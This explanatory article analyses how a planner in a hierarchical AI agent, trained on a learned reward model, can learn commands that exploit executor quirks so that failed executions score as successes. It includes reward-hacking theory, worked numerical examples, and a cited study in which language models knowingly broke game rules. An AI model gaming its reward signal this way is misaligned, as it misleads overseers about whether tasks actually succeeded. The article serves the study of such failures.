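# High-level planners that exploit executor quirks to game learned reward models

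## Planners, executors and learned reward models

A hierarchical agent is an AI system that divides its work between two policies, which are rules (now usually neural networks) that map observations to choices. The high-level policy, or planner, decides what should happen next and sends a command to the low-level policy, or executor. The executor turns the command into actions, such as motor movements in a robot or web searches in a software system, so the planner affects the world only through the executor. Engineers can train the planner by reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely when a high score follows it. For many tasks, the score comes from a learned reward model, another network that estimates how well the work went. A planner trained this way can come to prefer commands that the executor carries out in ways that score well without succeeding at the task. There is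 little direct evidence of the whole process, and most of the relevant experiments show only one part of it.

### How control passes between the levels

*Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the two-level loop with an agent that has to leave a building. The planner observes the current state and picks a subgoal, "go to the elevator". The executor then takes small actions until a termination rule signals that the subgoal is complete or it reaches a step limit. The planner then picks "take the elevator down" and, later, "walk out". With at most ten subgoals and at most fifty actions for each, an episode could contain five hundred actions, and the planner would influence them only through its choice of ten subgoals.

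In current robots, the planner and executor are often both large pretrained models. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) studied such systems at Google DeepMind. Their planner is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. It writes a short instruction based on the task and the scene. Their executor is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction in words to motor actions. They compared several rules for when to hand control back to the planner. A separate detector that signals when the instruction is complete worked well. For a simple timer, they recommend an interval of four to eight seconds.

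Adding a planner above the VLA helped on long tasks. In simulation, the VLA alone completed 25 per cent of the tasks that needed several skills in sequence, while the best combination of planner and VLA completed 67 per cent. A simple hierarchy did not improve results on short tasks. On a real robot that had to place fruits on plates of matching colour, the VLA alone placed 3 of 15 correctly and the best hierarchy placed 12.

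The wording of an instruction also matters, apart from its meaning. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA on a single instruction, it became less responsive to others, and the success rate of the hierarchy built on it fell from 73 to 32 per cent. Planners did better when given a written summary of what the VLA had managed in earlier episodes. These planners were prompted, not trained, so the study cannot show gaming. It does show that good planning ordinarily uses knowledge of the executor's habits, the same knowledge that gaming relies on.

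Software systems use the same arrangement, but call the planner an orchestrator and the executors subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 system in which a lead agent analyses the user's question, writes subtasks and starts several subagents. Each subagent searches the web and returns its findings, and the lead agent then decides whether to search further or compile an answer. Early commands were too vague. When told to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator's command to each new subagent includes a subgoal, selected background material, a set of tools and a budget. The subagent then works until it submits a result.

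Anthropic improved its lead agent mainly by rewriting prompts. Other groups train the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and leave the subagents' parameters frozen, as in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). *E3-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the executors as "part of the execution environment". The orchestrator therefore adapts to the subagents' habits during training, and since the subagents cannot improve, every gain has to come from better choices by the orchestrator. *E3-Orch* scores final answers against reference answers, which leaves less room for error than the freer judgements of a learned reward model.

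### Where the score comes from

Many tasks have no formula for success. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a reward would have to be some unknown function of the robot's sensors. Their solution was to learn the function from comparisons. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. A network, the reward model, assigns a number to every moment of each clip, and training adjusts those numbers until they predict the person's choices. The prediction follows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice from 1952:

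$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, *o* and *a* are the observation and action at each moment *t*, and r̂ is the reward model. The left side is the probability that the person prefers the first clip. This probability depends only on the difference between the clips' total predicted rewards. Equal totals give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives about 95 per cent. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the person's actual choices, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the clip the person preferred. Adding the same constant to every clip's total would change no prediction, so the totals have an order and a spacing but no natural zero.

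The agent trains on the predicted rewards while people keep comparing new clips and the reward model keeps learning from their comparisons. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons. In their main experiments, contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison. A reward model trained on such data cannot learn distinctions that people could not make from the clips or did not take the time to make.

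Success labels are the other common source. A person or a program marks whole executions as successes or failures, and the network learns to predict the mark. The reward model in *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) predicts both final success and progress towards it from an instruction and at most eight camera frames. It receives no object positions from the simulator. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) combined labels with comparisons, using more than a million recorded executions from 21 types of robot. For an expert demonstration of *T* frames, they set the progress at frame *t* to *t/T*, so "progress" in effect means how far through a competent performance the current frame appears to be. They also paired videos with the wrong instruction and set their progress to zero, to stop the model from rewarding skilful behaviour on some other task.

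A general language model can fill the same role without special training. Engineers prompt it to compare two answers, or to grade one against a list of criteria, and use its verdict as the score. Anthropic's judge, for example, scored criteria such as factual accuracy, completeness and the match between claims and cited sources from 0.0 to 1.0, though the company used it for evaluation and not as a training reward. Engineers can turn a comparison into a training reward by using the probability that the judge picks the new answer over a reference answer. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many rival answers the new answer beats. *RightDiff* (2026) describes prompted judges as prone to "stylistic shortcuts".

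### Reward hacking, step by step

All these scores stand in for the success that the designers want to measure. The literature calls the score used in training the proxy reward and the intended success the true reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and so closes its eyes. Real cases followed soon after, including a robot in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* that only appeared to be grasping an object.

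*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that optimisation raise the proxy reward while degrading the true one. The looser definition suits planners better, because a planner that never managed the task has little true reward to lose. Reward models make mistakes on many kinds of behaviour, but under either definition hacking begins only when training moves behaviour towards those mistakes.

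In a hierarchical agent, the score can diverge from the intended outcome at several points. Suppose the task is to put a lemon on a yellow plate, the executor is a frozen VLA, and the reward model receives the task and eight frames from one fixed camera. The first such point is the planner's command, which may ask for less than the task does. For example, "move the lemon to the yellow plate" does not require the lemon to come to rest on the plate.

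The executor then acts for several seconds, and its behaviour may differ from the command. A regular difference of this kind is an executor quirk. For example, this VLA might tend to let go early when the command contains "move", leaving the lemon on the table against the near rim of the plate. The next gap is between the behaviour and the record of it. Eight frames leave out most of the motion, and from the camera's angle a lemon in front of the plate may look much like a lemon on it. Finally, the reward model turns the frames into a number, and it may ignore a visible difference, such as a shadow in the wrong place. A blind spot is a difference between success and failure that the frames do not show or the reward model ignores. A false positive is a failed execution that the reward model scores like a success.

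The planner receives only the score. Suppose the score is 1 for apparent success and 0 otherwise. If "put the lemon on the plate" leads to a real success in six of ten attempts, it averages 0.6. If "move the lemon to the plate" leads to three real successes and five false positives in ten attempts, it averages 0.8. Training will make the second command more frequent than the first, although it really succeeds only half as often.

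A research system has the same gaps. An orchestrator might ask for a citation after every claim, and a subagent that tends to attach plausible but irrelevant links would supply citations that don't support the claims. A judge could catch this by reading the linked pages, but if it receives only the finished text, it may give a false citation the same score as a true one.

In the lemon example, selection by reward is enough to produce the behaviour. The planner need not understand the camera, represent the reward model or intend to deceive. Amodei and colleagues cite a clear case of this, in which a genetic algorithm meant to evolve a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. Such an algorithm keeps the variants that score well and discards the rest, without any concept of a radio. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*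 (2026) likewise describes reward hacking as typically a blind process of optimisation, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that explanations of it need not assume a malicious agent.

The gaming can still be intentional. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models playing games acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, and a model that had cheated once in a run almost always cheated again. The written reasoning is better evidence of intent than the repeated cheating, since a habit left by earlier training would also repeat. A planner built on a capable language model might therefore knowingly game its reward model, but finding that it was unaware of doing so would not be evidence that no gaming occurred.

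### Hierarchy as an aid to oversight

Safety researchers first became interested in hierarchical reinforcement learning because it seemed to help train agents whose true objective is impractical to evaluate often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of an agent that cleans an office. The true objective is how satisfied a user would be after inspecting the office for hours, but training has to rely on signals that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the top-level agent takes a small number of abstract actions over long stretches of time, so it can learn from infrequent rewards. It delegates each action to subagents and gives them a synthetic reward for completing it correctly, so they still receive frequent feedback. Humans then need to judge only the top-level agent's few decisions.

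Le and colleagues later found a similar way to reduce the work of the people who supply feedback. Checking whether a robot has reached the elevator takes much less effort than marking the right action at every step. Their method assumes that if an expert agrees with each subgoal and each execution passes a check, the whole task succeeds. This is reasonable when an expert does the checking. If a learned reward model does it instead, the assumption holds only to the extent that the executions that pass are real successes, and each check now covers a long stretch of behaviour that nobody has examined.

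Amodei and colleagues warned in a footnote to their proposal that subagents may take actions that do not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as a human may worry that the top-level agent's actions do not serve the human's. In both cases, the agent lower in the hierarchy fails to serve the party above it.

Gaming a reward model is a different fault because the planner uses the first of these failures to cause the second. The executor departs from its command, and this raises the planner's score when it should lower it, so the planner learns to exploit the departure. The executor needs no goals of its own for this and can stay frozen throughout training, provided it has one consistent quirk.

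## How training leads a planner to commands that fool the reward model

### The planner's decision problem

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how each action changes the situation (the dynamics), and a reward. For a planner above a frozen executor, the actions are commands. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) applies this framework to a planner that instructs a robot in words. The situation consists of the camera images, the state of the robot's joints and the task description, and the action is a string of text. The VLA reads the string and moves the robot for a few steps, then the planner sees the result and writes another string. The dynamics therefore combine the VLA with the physical world.

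Suppose the planner issues command *g* in situation *s*, and an execution τ follows, made up of situations *s*ₜ and low-level actions *a*ₜ. The probability of that execution is

$$P(\tau \mid s, g) = \prod_t \pi_E(a_t \mid s_t, g)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where π_E is the executor and *p* describes how the world responds. The planner's parameters appear nowhere on the right-hand side. The planner can choose *g*, but it cannot change either factor. A VLA that lets go of objects early when it reads "move" is, for the planner, in the same category as a slippery table. Both affect what follows a command, and training adapts the planner to both.

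Jeong and colleagues reward their planner for real success. Gaming becomes possible when the score of a learned reward model, r̂(τ), takes the place of that reward. If an execution's score beats the recent average *b*, the training algorithm makes the command more likely in that situation, and otherwise less likely. On average, each update moves the planner's parameters θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r(\tau) - b)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(g \mid s)\big]$$

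The update uses the planner's probability for the command and the final score, but no information about the executor's internal workings. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a small selector that picks inputs for a frozen robot policy: the selector's trainable probabilities alone determine how training changes the likelihood of a whole execution. Over many repetitions, luck in individual executions averages out, so training changes a command's probability according to its mean proxy reward, r̄(*s*, *g*), the average of r̂(τ) over all the executions the command might produce.

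### What gaming requires

A hypothetical planner with three commands, A, B and C, shows how these averages can mislead. It starts out choosing each command with probability one third. The executor is partly random, so each command has fixed chances of producing a success, a false positive or a plain failure. The reward model gives .65 to a success, .70 to a false positive and .15 to a plain failure.

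| Command | Success | False positive | Plain failure | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .50 | .10 | .40 | .455 |
| B | .20 | .70 | .10 | .635 |
| C | .05 | .05 | .90 | .2025 |

The mean for B, for example, is .20 × .65 + .70 × .70 + .10 × .15 = .635. A succeeds most often, but B has the highest mean, so training will favour B.

This result depends on a quirk in the executor, a blind spot in the reward model that covers the resulting behavior, and a planner able to find the command that triggers it. Suppose B asks for the same task as A in slightly different words. The quirk is that the executor regularly responds to B by doing something else. If it carried out B as faithfully as A, the two commands would have the same mean reward. The planner might still fool the reward model, but only by asking for the failure outright, which a person reading the commands could notice.

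Without the blind spot, a false positive would score .15, like any other failure. The mean would be .40 for A and .25 for B. The quirk would still exist, but it would only make B a poor command, so training would steer the planner away from B.

The planner must also issue B at least occasionally during training, because training can reinforce only commands that the planner tries. If its chance of issuing B is one in ten thousand on each attempt, it has a 61 per cent chance of never issuing B in five thousand attempts. All three conditions can be met to varying degrees, and the third depends heavily on how far training lets the planner move from its initial behaviour.

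### The best policy under a KL penalty

Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually add a KL penalty. It charges the policy for its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy π₀, a measure that is zero when the two agree and grows as the trained policy favours choices that π₀ seldom made. For a planner in a single situation, training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_g \pi(g)\,\bar r(g) - \beta \sum_g \pi(g) \log \frac{\pi(g)}{\pi_0(g)}$$

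The coefficient β is the price of moving away from π₀. A large β means light optimisation, and a small β means heavy optimisation.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(g) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(g)\, e^{\bar r(g)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_g \pi_0(g)\, e^{\bar r(g)/\beta}$$

Each command's starting probability is multiplied by the exponential of its mean proxy reward divided by β, and *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r̄(*g*) = β log(π_β(*g*)/π₀(*g*)) + β log *Z*. Putting this in place of r̄(*g*) in the objective makes the π₀ terms cancel:

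$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β, so no other policy does as well. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole sequence of states. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this result as updating a prior belief, with π₀ as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. It also shows that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring option, which is B in the example.

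The formula shows how much protection a starting policy gives. Training multiplies the odds of B against A by exp((.635 − .455)/β), which is about 1.2 when β is 1, about 6 when β is 0.1 and about 66 million when β is 0.01. If B starts out a thousand times less likely than A, it will still be about 165 times less likely than A after training at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it will be about 66,000 times more likely than A, if training runs long enough to sample it.

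### Why a command's mean counts

A similar formula reweights whole executions, multiplying the starting probability of each by exp(r̂(τ)/β), where r̂(τ) is that execution's own score. This would be optimal for an agent that could control everything that happens, including the executor's random variation, but a planner cannot.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that ignoring this limit distorts the calculated value of an action, which should be the average over its possible results. Reweighting whole executions replaces that average with a "soft" maximum, which one excellent result can dominate even if it is unlikely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the warning and describes the resulting policies as risk-seeking. Levine corrects the problem by holding the dynamics fixed and letting only the policy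 change, which restores the ordinary average. For a planner, the frozen executor is part of those fixed dynamics.

The planner's optimum and a reweighting of whole executions can favour different commands. Suppose one command always scores .5, while another scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the planner's optimum favours the first command by a factor of about 55, whereas reweighting whole executions would favour the second by a factor of about 15. In the three-command example at the same β, reweighting executions would leave almost no plain failures. The planner's optimum leaves 15 per cent, because the planner cannot issue B and keep only the attempts that fool the reward model.

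A quirk has to be reliable to be useful to the planner. If a command fools the reward model once in a hundred attempts and clearly fails the rest of the time, its average reward stays low even if that one score is high.

When a task takes several commands, the score arrives only after the last one. In the formula, r̄(*g*) gives way to *Q*(*s*, *g*), the average value of the situations that the executor might leave behind. For the last command this is just the mean score. The value of an earlier situation is

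$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_g \pi_0(g \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,g)/\beta}$$

This is a soft maximum over later commands, which is valid because the planner chooses them. The executor's behaviour is still simply averaged. A command that does nothing suspicious itself can therefore become more likely because it puts the robot in a position where a later command triggers the quirk.

### Light and heavy optimisation

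The table below applies the formula to the three commands at different values of β.

| β | A | B | C | Success | False positive | Plain failure | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | .33 | .33 | .33 | .25 | .28 | .47 | .43 |
| 1 | .34 | .40 | .26 | .26 | .33 | .41 | .46 |
| 0.3 | .31 | .56 | .13 | .27 | .43 | .30 | .52 |
| 0.1 | .14 | .85 | .01 | .24 | .61 | .15 | .60 |
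| No penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 | .20 | .70 | .10 | .64 |

Light optimisation raises both success and false positives, mostly because C, which nearly always fails, loses probability to A and B. Success peaks at about .27 when β is near 0.3. By then C has little probability left to lose, so B can grow only by taking probability from A, and success begins to fall. Once β drops below about 0.12, the planner succeeds less often than it did before training. Always choosing A would give .50, so even at its peak the trained planner achieves less than a tenth of the possible improvement. The mean score rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to detect the fall in success.

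*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains such turns geometrically. Training moves in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches the boundary of what any policy can achieve, then has to continue along that boundary. If the proxy and true rewards point in sufficiently different directions, moving along the boundary lowers the true reward. In the example, training reaches the boundary when the probability of C falls to zero.

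A simple rule predicts what light optimisation does. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent when its average score is higher than the average over all executions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a version of it for chatbots that agree with a user's false beliefs. Light training increases such agreement if, on average, agreeing answers score higher than correcting ones. Luo and colleagues carried the rule over to robots and tested it in simulation and on hardware. With λ standing for 1/β, the strength of optimisation, the rule for an outcome *c* is

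$$\frac{1}{p(c)}\,\frac{dp(c)}{d\lambda} = \bar r_c - \bar r \qquad \text{at } \lambda = 0$$

Here *p*(*c*) is the outcome's share of all executions, r̄_c is its average score and r̄ is the average score overall. The left side is the outcome's proportional growth as optimisation begins. In the example, successes score .65 and false positives .70, while the average is .43, so both should grow. False positives only have to score above the average to grow, even if successes score higher. This is easy when the starting planner is bad at the task, because plain failures lower the average.

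For a planner, however, the rule is only approximate, because training can't select each execution separately. The exact version replaces an outcome's own score with the mean proxy reward of the commands that led to it. In the example, two thirds of the successes come from A and most of the rest come from B, so the average for success is .49. Most false positives come from B, and their average is .59. Both averages are above .43, so both outcomes grow, but success starts growing at only a quarter of the rate that the simpler rule predicts.

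The two versions agree exactly when each command always leads to the same outcome. When the executor is very unreliable, they can predict changes in opposite directions. Suppose a planner chooses equally often between two other commands, D and E. D succeeds 40 per cent of the time and otherwise fails plainly, for a mean score of .35. E never succeeds but produces a false positive 70 per cent of the time, for a mean score of .535. Successes score .65, well above the overall average of .44, so the simpler rule predicts more of them. But only D produces successes, and even the lightest optimisation shifts probability from D to E, so successes become less frequent.

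The formula holds within each situation, so applying it to averages pooled across many situations adds another approximation. Pooling can hide commands that score well in one situation and badly in another. Luo and colleagues treat their calculation as exact, apart from errors in estimating the averages, for a selector that always starts from the same scene, and as approximate for one that sees a new image each time.

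### How an accurate reward model can mislead a planner

Engineers often judge a reward model by its error on held-out examples. Low error does not guarantee low regret, which is the gap in true reward between the trained policy and the best policy available. This is the central claim of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which Luo and colleagues cite as a reason to examine how a reward model scores particular kinds of failure.

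Part of the explanation is that optimisation changes the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model learns from one distribution of behaviour and then has to score another, produced by the optimised policy. Good average accuracy on the first distribution is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the behaviours that optimisation makes more common. Suppose that the labelled executions in the example came from a planner that issued B once in a hundred attempts. False positives from B would make up 0.7 per cent of the data, so a reward model that misjudged every one of them would lose at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. If the planner always issued B after training, those false positives would make up 70 per cent of its executions.

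A single accuracy figure can also hide a weakness that affects a sizable share of failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Luo and colleagues show that it is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by each kind's share. If a tenth of failures resemble successes so closely that the reward model does no better than chance at telling them apart, and it separates the rest perfectly, its AUROC is .1 × .5 + .9 × 1 = .95. An engineer would probably consider that a good result, even though the reward model cannot detect the failures that training will make more common.

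A planner can be misled even by a reward model that ranks every execution correctly. Suppose false positives in the three-command example scored .50 instead of .70. Every success, at .65, would then outrank every failure, and the AUROC would be 1. But the mean score would be .435 for A and .495 for B, so heavy optimisation would still end at B. B wins whenever false positives score above .40. Command B, which reliably produces near-successes, beats A, which succeeds unreliably, because the planner compares average scores, and these depend on the distances between scores as well as their order.

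*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also points out that accuracy measures only how a reward model orders outputs, not how far apart their scores are. Its main concern is slow learning, and it proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if the scores are too close together. It also notes that more accurate models are usually less open to reward hacking, and that a perfectly accurate one is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. A planner can't choose among results this way during training. It picks a command before knowing how the executor will carry it out, so it has to accept the whole range of possible results.

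For a planner, the important order is the order of the commands. If ranking them by mean score gives the same order as ranking them by true success rate, heavier optimisation never lowers success in a single-command task. This is because the change in success as 1/β increases equals the covariance between the commands' success rates and their mean scores, which cannot be negative when the two rise together. In the example, swapping A and B in the ranking is enough to make heavy optimisation harmful.

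### Comparison with a single-level policy

Formally, this is ordinary reward hacking with commands in place of actions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from the true reward. They prove that when an agent may choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is not hackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and it applies to a planner's decision problem as to any other.

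Hackable pairs exist even when the proxy ranks the commands correctly. Suppose the true success rates of A, B and C are still .50, .20 and .05, and their mean scores are .60, .50 and .10. A planner that always issues B scores higher on average than one that chooses between A and C by coin toss (.50 against .35), but it succeeds less often (20 per cent of the time against 27.5 per cent). Training would still end at A, the best command. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

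A frozen executor limits the policies that the planner can produce, but this does not guarantee that the reward model is safe from hacking. A planner that must commit to one command from a fixed list has a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of policies, some proxy exists that is neither hackable, trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail in this theorem by excluding degenerate sets in which the policies differ along only one dimension of behaviour. The theorem does not show that a reward model trained on human judgements will be such a proxy, and in the example the reward model is hackable with only three commands.

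The planner's reach is still more limited than that of a single-level policy, which chooses the low-level actions itself. A single-level policy could learn to produce a false positive on every attempt. The planner in the example cannot exceed 70 per cent, the rate at which B produces them. A single-level policy can also develop movements that it never made before training. Luo and colleagues say this is why reweighting the starting executions only approximates the effect of fine-tuning a whole robot policy. With a frozen executor, new behaviour can come only from new commands, or from known commands in new situations and sequences. For instance, the planner cannot refine a gripper's position by a few millimetres to suit the camera unless some command already has that effect.

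The frozen executor makes it much easier for the planner to find commands that fool the reward model. In the building example of Le and colleagues, an episode contained up to 500 actions but only ten subgoals. With three possible subgoals at each decision, there are 59,049 complete plans. With four possible movements at each step, there are 4⁵⁰⁰ action sequences, a number with more than three hundred digits. No learning algorithm tries every possibility, but random exploration is much harder in the larger space. Small random changes to a robot's movements seldom result in it lifting a lemon and setting it down neatly in the wrong place, whereas a single command can produce that entire behaviour at the first attempt. Such a coherent failure is more likely than random movement to resemble success.

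Jeong and colleagues found that steering a frozen VLA with language took less experience than fine-tuning the VLA directly, which they attribute to working at a higher level of abstraction. They optimised for real success, so their result shows that the search is efficient but not that it finds false positives. Luo and colleagues offer a closer comparison, using a faulty reward model. On a task in which a robot had to open a particular drawer, fine-tuning the whole policy raised both success and false positives. In some runs, training only a selector over the frozen policy increased false positives until they displaced successes. The two set-ups also differed in their training algorithms, among other things, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing the executor. It does show that heavy optimisation can reduce success even when the executor is frozen.

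## Executor quirks a planner can learn to trigger

Researchers have documented many executor quirks in VLAs, mostly with LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Others have built planners that work out which commands succeed with a particular executor. These planners were built for real success, so they show that a planner can find and use quirks, but not that it will game a reward model.

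### How behaviour departs from the command

Two commands with the same meaning can produce different behaviour. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, tested NVIDIA's VLA GR00T N1.7 on a scene with two bowls. When the instruction named the bowl on the "wooden cabinet", the robot completed all 50 episodes. With five synonyms for the cabinet, including "dresser" and "bureau", it completed 67.6 per cent. In another task, the correct bowl stood next to a ramekin, a small baking dish. The robot succeeded in only 12.8 per cent of episodes when synonyms replaced "ramekin", but in 70.9 per cent when made-up words did.

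In these tests, nouns mattered more than verbs. The same VLA still succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time when Kurihara and Sunamoto changed the verb or the word order but kept the noun. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports the same pattern in language-model agents, where synonyms for objects lowered success far more than any rewording of the action.

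Some executors almost entirely ignore their instructions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the starting scene fixed and changed the instruction to one for another task that was possible there. On one set of LIBERO tasks, a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT completed the scene's usual task in 97 to 100 per cent of episodes and the requested task in at most 1 per cent. Gibberish instructions made no difference either. Outside LIBERO, *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6 per cent of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that received them.

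Few VLAs ignore language this completely on every task. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that random sentences lowered success in all four models it tested. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that two VLAs barely reacted to abstract rephrasing or to the names of absent objects, but reacted strongly to direction words. A planner gains no influence by changing a word the executor ignores, so a quirk is useful for gaming only where the executor responds to the command in the wrong way.

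One such quirk is choosing objects by position. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six VLAs closed it almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) describes a case where the arm picked up whatever stood at the old location and dropped it in the basket.

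Zhang and colleagues also kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three VLAs still went to the location for the original task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in training, whether or not it was there now. A planner directing π0, π0-FAST or π0.5 could therefore learn to send the robot to a location by naming the object that had been there in training.

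The quirk can occur even when the executor has located the object. Within π0.5, Zhang and colleagues separately blocked two routes by which the instruction influences movement. Under a stricter count that excluded reaches a memorised location could explain, blocking the route through the camera image cut correct reaches from 29 to 0 in 200 episodes, while blocking the direct route from words to actions raised them to 64. The model had located the moved object, but the association between the object's name and its old location usually determined where it reached.

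Executors also act on commands they cannot carry out. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six VLA checkpoints an empty instruction, and the robot started moving in every episode. With five of the six, it often completed a task nobody had requested. Two versions of GR00T also moved when the instruction was impossible. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot was told to pick up salad dressing that was no longer in the scene, and it went through the grasping motion where the bottle usually stood. Because the executor seldom refuses, almost any command a planner tries will produce behaviour for the reward model to score.

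The evidence for early stopping is less direct. In the cabinet task, 81 of the 250 episodes with synonyms failed, and in 54 of those the gripper came within 10 centimetres of the right bowl. Kurihara and Sunamoto's measurements of the approach and final success do not distinguish a stalled arm from a missed grasp or a dropped bowl. *STVLA* (2026) offers a general reason for stalling: a policy that sees only the current image may confuse two similar-looking stages of a task, and then repeat a step or stop making progress.

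### Searching for commands that work

Jeong and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a planner can discover such quirks. They used a small vision-language model as the planner for a frozen π0.5.

To begin training, the researchers recorded 50 videos of the VLA performing each task, and another model labelled each frame with the current step, such as "pick up the object". They then fine-tuned the planner to produce these labels from the camera images. This taught the planner to give sensible commands, but not which ones the VLA carried out well.

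In the search stage that followed, the planner produced a sequence of commands for the whole task, and GPT-5.4 wrote 16 versions of it with the same meaning but different verbs, nouns or both. In simulation, the researchers ran the VLA 25 times with each version and another 75 times with the best eight. On the real robot, they ran it 10 times and then 20. They kept the version whose success rate improved most over that of the original task instruction. In the distillation stage, they fine-tuned the planner on 50 successful executions of the winning sequence for each task, so that it could produce similar commands without repeating the search.

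The planner could still choose badly in new situations, so the researchers trained a small network to predict from the first image and the task whether steering would help. If the predicted improvement was negative, the VLA received the original instruction. To calibrate this test, they collected cases in which steering had lowered success and raised the threshold until only about a tenth of them passed. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that on average at most 10 per cent of harmful cases pass, if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

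Jeong and colleagues report relative gains of 24.7 per cent in simulation and 65.0 per cent on hardware. Success in the simulated training environment rose from 51.2 to 63.8 per cent, or about 13 percentage points. On the real robot, average success on the four training tasks in their original form rose from 50.0 to 82.5 per cent. The table gives success rates in per cent for the simulated settings and for the least steerable real task, in which the robot had to put a bowl on a microwave and close the door.

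| Setting | Original instruction | After narration only | After search | With calibrated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, training environment | 51.2 | 55.0 | 63.9 | 63.8 |
| Same environment, added objects | 46.7 | 47.3 | 55.0 | 54.2 |
| Different scene | 92.4 | 89.1 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| Different scene, added objects | 89.8 | 81.2 | 88.5 | 90.9 |
| Real microwave task | 73.3 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
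| Real microwave task, reworded | 66.7 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 70.0 |

Most of the gain in the training environment came from trying commands on the executor, which added about 9 points after narration alone had added about 4. The final result changed little when the researchers used 10 or 30 narrated videos per task instead of 50. Outside that environment, the planner trained only on narration gave plausible commands that lowered success in both different scenes and in both versions of the microwave task.

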